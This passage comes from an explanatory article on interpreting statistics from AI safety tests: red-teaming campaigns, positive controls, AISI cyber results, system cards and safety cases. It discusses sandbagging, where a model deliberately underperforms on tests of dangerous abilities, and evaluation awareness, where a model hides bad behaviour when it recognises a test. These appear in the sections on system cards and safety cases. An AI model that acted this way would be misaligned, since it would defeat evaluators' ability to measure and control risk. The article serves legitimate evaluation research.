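in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt has a probability of 0.1 with an unsafe model and 0.9 with a safe one. The ratio is 1/9, or 3.17 bits. Someone who began with even odds should now give the model a 10% chance of being unsafe. To get as much from fixed prompts without a failure, where an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, a tester would need about 4,400 of them.

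The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in every row of the following table, but the evidence differs greatly.

| Success against safe models | After a failed attempt | After a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 in favour of safe (3.17 bits) | 9 to 1 in favour of unsafe |
| 85% | 1.5 to 1 in favour of safe (0.58 bits) | 1.06 to 1 in favour of unsafe |
| 90% | No evidence | No evidence |

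Even in the last row, one success is enough to prove that the model can produce the harmful output. But if safe models produce it just as readily under this procedure, the success gives no reason to think this model is worse than they are. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and they don't describe any actual red team.

### Why a hundred probes are one trial

Suppose an expert spends a day on the chatbot and sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the previous answer, and none of them works. Kaur counts this as one failed trial, not 100 failed trials of 3.17 bits each, because the 90% and 10% are probabilities that a whole *campaign* succeeds. The messages also aren't independent. If the expert decided in the first hour that the chatbot's weak point was role-play, when it was really an obscure language, the remaining messages had little chance of working. Kaur warns that counting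 messages instead of campaigns is the most likely way for testers to misuse the formula in their own favour.

To get a second trial, red-teamers have to start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first attempt. Kaur calculates that if a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one, five failed campaigns give 15.85 bits of evidence that the model is safe. But this assumes that the chances stay the same for each campaign, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Suppose instead that 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones break in every campaign, and the rest never break. One failed campaign still gives 3.17 bits, but four more add nothing, because a model that didn't break in the first won't break in the others. Campaigns by two experts from the same company who learned the same techniques may be close to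 this case.

### Checking that the attack can work

A failed red-teaming campaign is reassuring only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. To check this, testers need a *positive control*, a model they already know has the dangerous ability or behaviour. They run the same procedure on the control and record how often the procedure succeeds. If the red team can't get the control to misbehave either, its failure with the model being tested may reflect only its own lack of skill. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

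A few trials on a control leave a lot of uncertainty about q₁. If 9 of 10 independent campaigns succeed, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to 99.7%. If q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign against the new chatbot could provide anywhere from 1 bit of evidence to more than 8.

Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires models that people have good reason to consider safe, and those reasons can't come from the same red-teaming procedure. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when nobody can estimate the rate, since this underestimates the discrimination. If the testers know only that fewer than half of campaigns succeed against safe models, a q₁ of 90% gives at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of discrimination.

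The control also has to resemble the system under test. If a developer makes the control by training a model to give harmful answers openly, a red team could succeed against it every time and still miss a model that behaves badly only in unusual circumstances. Kaur also warns about evaluation awareness. If the new chatbot recognizes the campaign as a test and hides its bad behaviour, the success rate on the control overstates the red team's chance of finding that behaviour, and a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

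## How do developers and public institutes justify sampled evaluations?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what it decided as a result. Government institutes also publish results from their own tests. A single successful run is enough to support some of the claims in these documents, but others go well beyond what a sample alone can establish.

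### Three attacks in ten

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. No model had completed it before. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

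AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access to them. One success would have proved that it could complete the simulated attack, so ten attempts are plenty for that purpose.

Its success rate is much less certain. The exact 95% intervals run from 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both versions had the same chance of success, nine successes in 20 attempts would still be split between them at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 in 37% of cases. With a uniform prior for each rate, the probability that the newer version is better is 90%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As further evidence of improvement, the newer version completed a second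 simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The intervals cover only the chance of success on this network. AISI collected ten outputs for a single input, so even a thousand more attempts at the same input would not show how much the success rate varies between networks.

AISI's chart of average progress through the 32 steps shades the range between each model's worst and best run. This range isn't a confidence interval, because it tends to widen as testers add runs, while a confidence interval for the average narrows. If the runs are independent, the next one has up to a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the first n. At the full budget, AISI ran some models ten times and others only five, so the chance is up to 18% for the first group and up to 33% for the second.

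AISI can't say for sure from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The earlier version never finished the second simulation, which involves industrial equipment. AISI doesn't conclude from this that the earlier version is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in front of that equipment.

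### Six long tasks

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. AISI says this applies to tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite." This condition is the linking assumption, which few published results include in the same sentence as the number.

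AISI calculated its error bars with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. This method draws a new set of tasks from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws runs within each task in the same way and recalculates the estimate. The spread of the estimates over 1,000 repetitions shows how much the result depends on which tasks and runs were in the test. Drawing whole tasks avoids treating repeated runs of the same task as if they were new tasks.

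But a bootstrap can only reuse existing results. The suite contains six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so resampling them will never produce a failure. A model that could complete only 80% of such tasks would still have a 26% chance of completing all six, and the 95% upper bound on the share that Mythos Preview can't complete is 39%. AISI acknowledges that the latest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure, and that more long tasks could move the estimate either way.

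### What recent system cards claim

System cards more often have to support a claim that a model is *not* dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, concludes that the model falls short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The stated reason is that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests and hadn't overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

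Such a comparison uses what Anthropic already knew about Mythos 5.1, but comparing two failure rates generally takes more tests than putting an upper limit on one, because both results contain sampling error. The conclusion also depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, and small changes can add up. Suppose a safety score has a margin of error of 5 points, and each of four successive models scores 3 points lower than the one before. Every comparison falls within the margin of error, but the score has dropped by 12 points. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

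The same card describes Opus 5.5's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error. So the test didn't establish a decline. It would rule out a decline large enough to matter only if the margin of error were small compared with such a decline.

Anthropic also writes that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets around the model's safeguards. As with any red-teaming campaign that finds no attack, the value of this finding depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

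Actual incidents can outweigh a good record in tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low." It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the evaluations used to assess each danger threshold from "additional informational assessments," so readers can see which results the company used for its decision. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes two of the card's findings that are hard to interpret separately. The new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Suppose a model never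 misbehaves when it suspects a test, and the share of tests it suspects rises from 60% to 80%. An unchanged measured failure rate of 0.4% would then mean that the rate in real use had doubled, from 1% to 2%. Suspicion can also make models behave worse, so nobody can conclude that this happened. But equal scores show equal safety only if awareness affects both models' scores in the same way.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a trial of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 with human participants. Thirteen of the 16 who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 who worked on a problem about rare earths. If these people were independent random draws, the 95% intervals would be 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%. But they worked in teams, so their answers probably aren't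 independent. The answers are also opinions about what would have happened without the model, and testing them would require a comparison with people who worked without it.

thezvi agrees with the decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the novel weapons threshold, but objects that nobody has explained what higher number would have crossed it. This criticism seems right. If a company hasn't said which result would change its decision, outsiders can't tell how much the sample contributed to it.

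Comparing companies is even harder. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that laboratories often test different things and, even when they report the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings.

### A random sample of 1,000 transcripts

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous abilities. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic says it checked for sandbagging by having a model grade 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from its own tests of dangerous abilities. The transcripts came from several versions of the model being tested, including two partly trained ones.

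If the grader flags none of the 1,000 transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share in which it would detect sandbagging. That bound applies to the mixture of versions. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final version, the bound for that version alone would be about 1.2%.

Inferring that sandbagging itself is rare requires an assumption about what the model writes down. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a sandbagging model would never mention it, but doesn't assume that the model always would. That assumption is too weak for a sample of this size. If the model sandbagged in 1% of the transcripts and revealed it in a tenth of those, the sample would contain about one visible case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

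### Four prompts in 328

Older disclosures often lacked even the raw counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result included an exact numerator and denominator for the rate of harmful outputs, and none included information about how far the outcomes depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover the 2026 system cards.

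The one exception was the model card for Claude 2, from July 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, though, 1,640 in all, and the four cases are prompts, not individual responses. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22% per response. The published count isn't enough to narrow that range. Kaur considers the rate per response the relevant one, because users receive responses. That is right for an ordinary user who asks once, but the rate per prompt is a better guide for someone seeking harmful instructions, who can ask five times.

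### Advice on error bars

Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats evaluations as experiments and complains that researchers have largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing and planning them. His statistical formulas work best with large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they show that these error bars are usually far too narrow on small, specialized benchmarks.

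AISI's ten attempts are few enough that the usual formula for a confidence interval is inaccurate. If 3 of the 10 succeed, it gives a 95% interval of 2% to 58%, whereas the exact binomial method gives 7% to 65%.

Even a few hundred prompts may not be enough when failures are rare. If a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts and a tester draws 300, the usual "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. Most misses occur when the sample contains at most one failure, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian and non-Bayesian alternatives that are easy to use.

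NIST has concentrated on what a score is supposed to measure. It observes in one post that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to say whether a score measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, the distinction described earlier. The usual error bars are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the fixed questions.

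The NIST report also recommends a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system. This method gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but requires more assumptions. In NIST's summary, a group of AI systems scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. The systems answered each table question fairly consistently, but did much better on some than on others. On the fallacy questions, more of the variation was between repeated answers to the same question. An evaluator who can fund more runs should therefore look for new table questions, but may gain more from repeating the fallacy questions.

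There is less official advice on interpreting safety tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft guide in early 2026 and wrote that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

### From a sample to a safety case

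A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence or further argument for each claim. A sampled result can support one of these claims. Suppose the chatbot has passed 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the company's log, and the company wants to limit how often harmful answers reach its users.

| Premise | Upper bound on the failure rate | What could support the premise |
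|---|---|---|
| The random draws were independent, and the grader found no failures | 0.1% | A record of the draw and the results |
| The grader catches at least 80% of failures | 0.125% | Planting known failures |
| No prompt is more than twice as probable in use as in the log | 0.25% | A release to the same customers |
| Each prompt fails at least half as often in the test as in use | 0.5% | Random checks of live traffic with earlier models |
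| A filter stops at least 90% of the harmful answers | 0.05% | Attacks on the chatbot and filter together |

The sample supports only the first row. A record of how earlier forecasts compared with results after release can help support the third and fourth, if the next release resembles the earlier ones. At a million conversations a day, the final bound allows up to 500 harmful answers daily. The safety case must also include a premise about how bad those answers would be, since 500 rude replies would do far less harm than 500 usable recipes for poison.

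The 95% confidence from the sample doesn't carry over to the conclusion. If the five premises are independent and a reviewer gives each a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is 77%. If they aren't independent, it could be as low as 75%.

Kaur proposes a 22-entry form for developers to complete before they use a clean red-teaming result in a safety case. The form asks for the exact counts, what the developer counted as one trial, the number of responses per prompt, and how often the procedure succeeds against safe and unsafe models. For rare harms, the developer must also say whether any feasible number of tests could provide the required evidence and, if not, what other evidence it is relying on. Kaur claims that laboratories already have all the necessary data. This seems too optimistic, since Kaur also concedes that the success rate against safe models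 is hard to estimate.

More tests add little evidence to a safety case if they share a weakness, as with repeated red-teaming campaigns. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognizing every test and behaving well in all of them. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe must still give it at least a 1 in 6 chance of being unsafe, whether it has passed one test suite or fifty. Kaur makes a more general version of this argument, but isn't confident that such limits can be calculated for real safety cases, which combine numbers with qualitative arguments.

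Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is close to a safety case of this mixed kind. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, most of which express likelihood in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so a reader can't multiply the probabilities together. Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, because a flaw in one needn't affect the others. But Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If the earlier models behaved well partly because they recognized tests, evaluation awareness could undermine both of these reasons. The argument also relies on the claim that the company's analysis of possible threats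 is sufficient, which no sample of the model's behaviour can establish.
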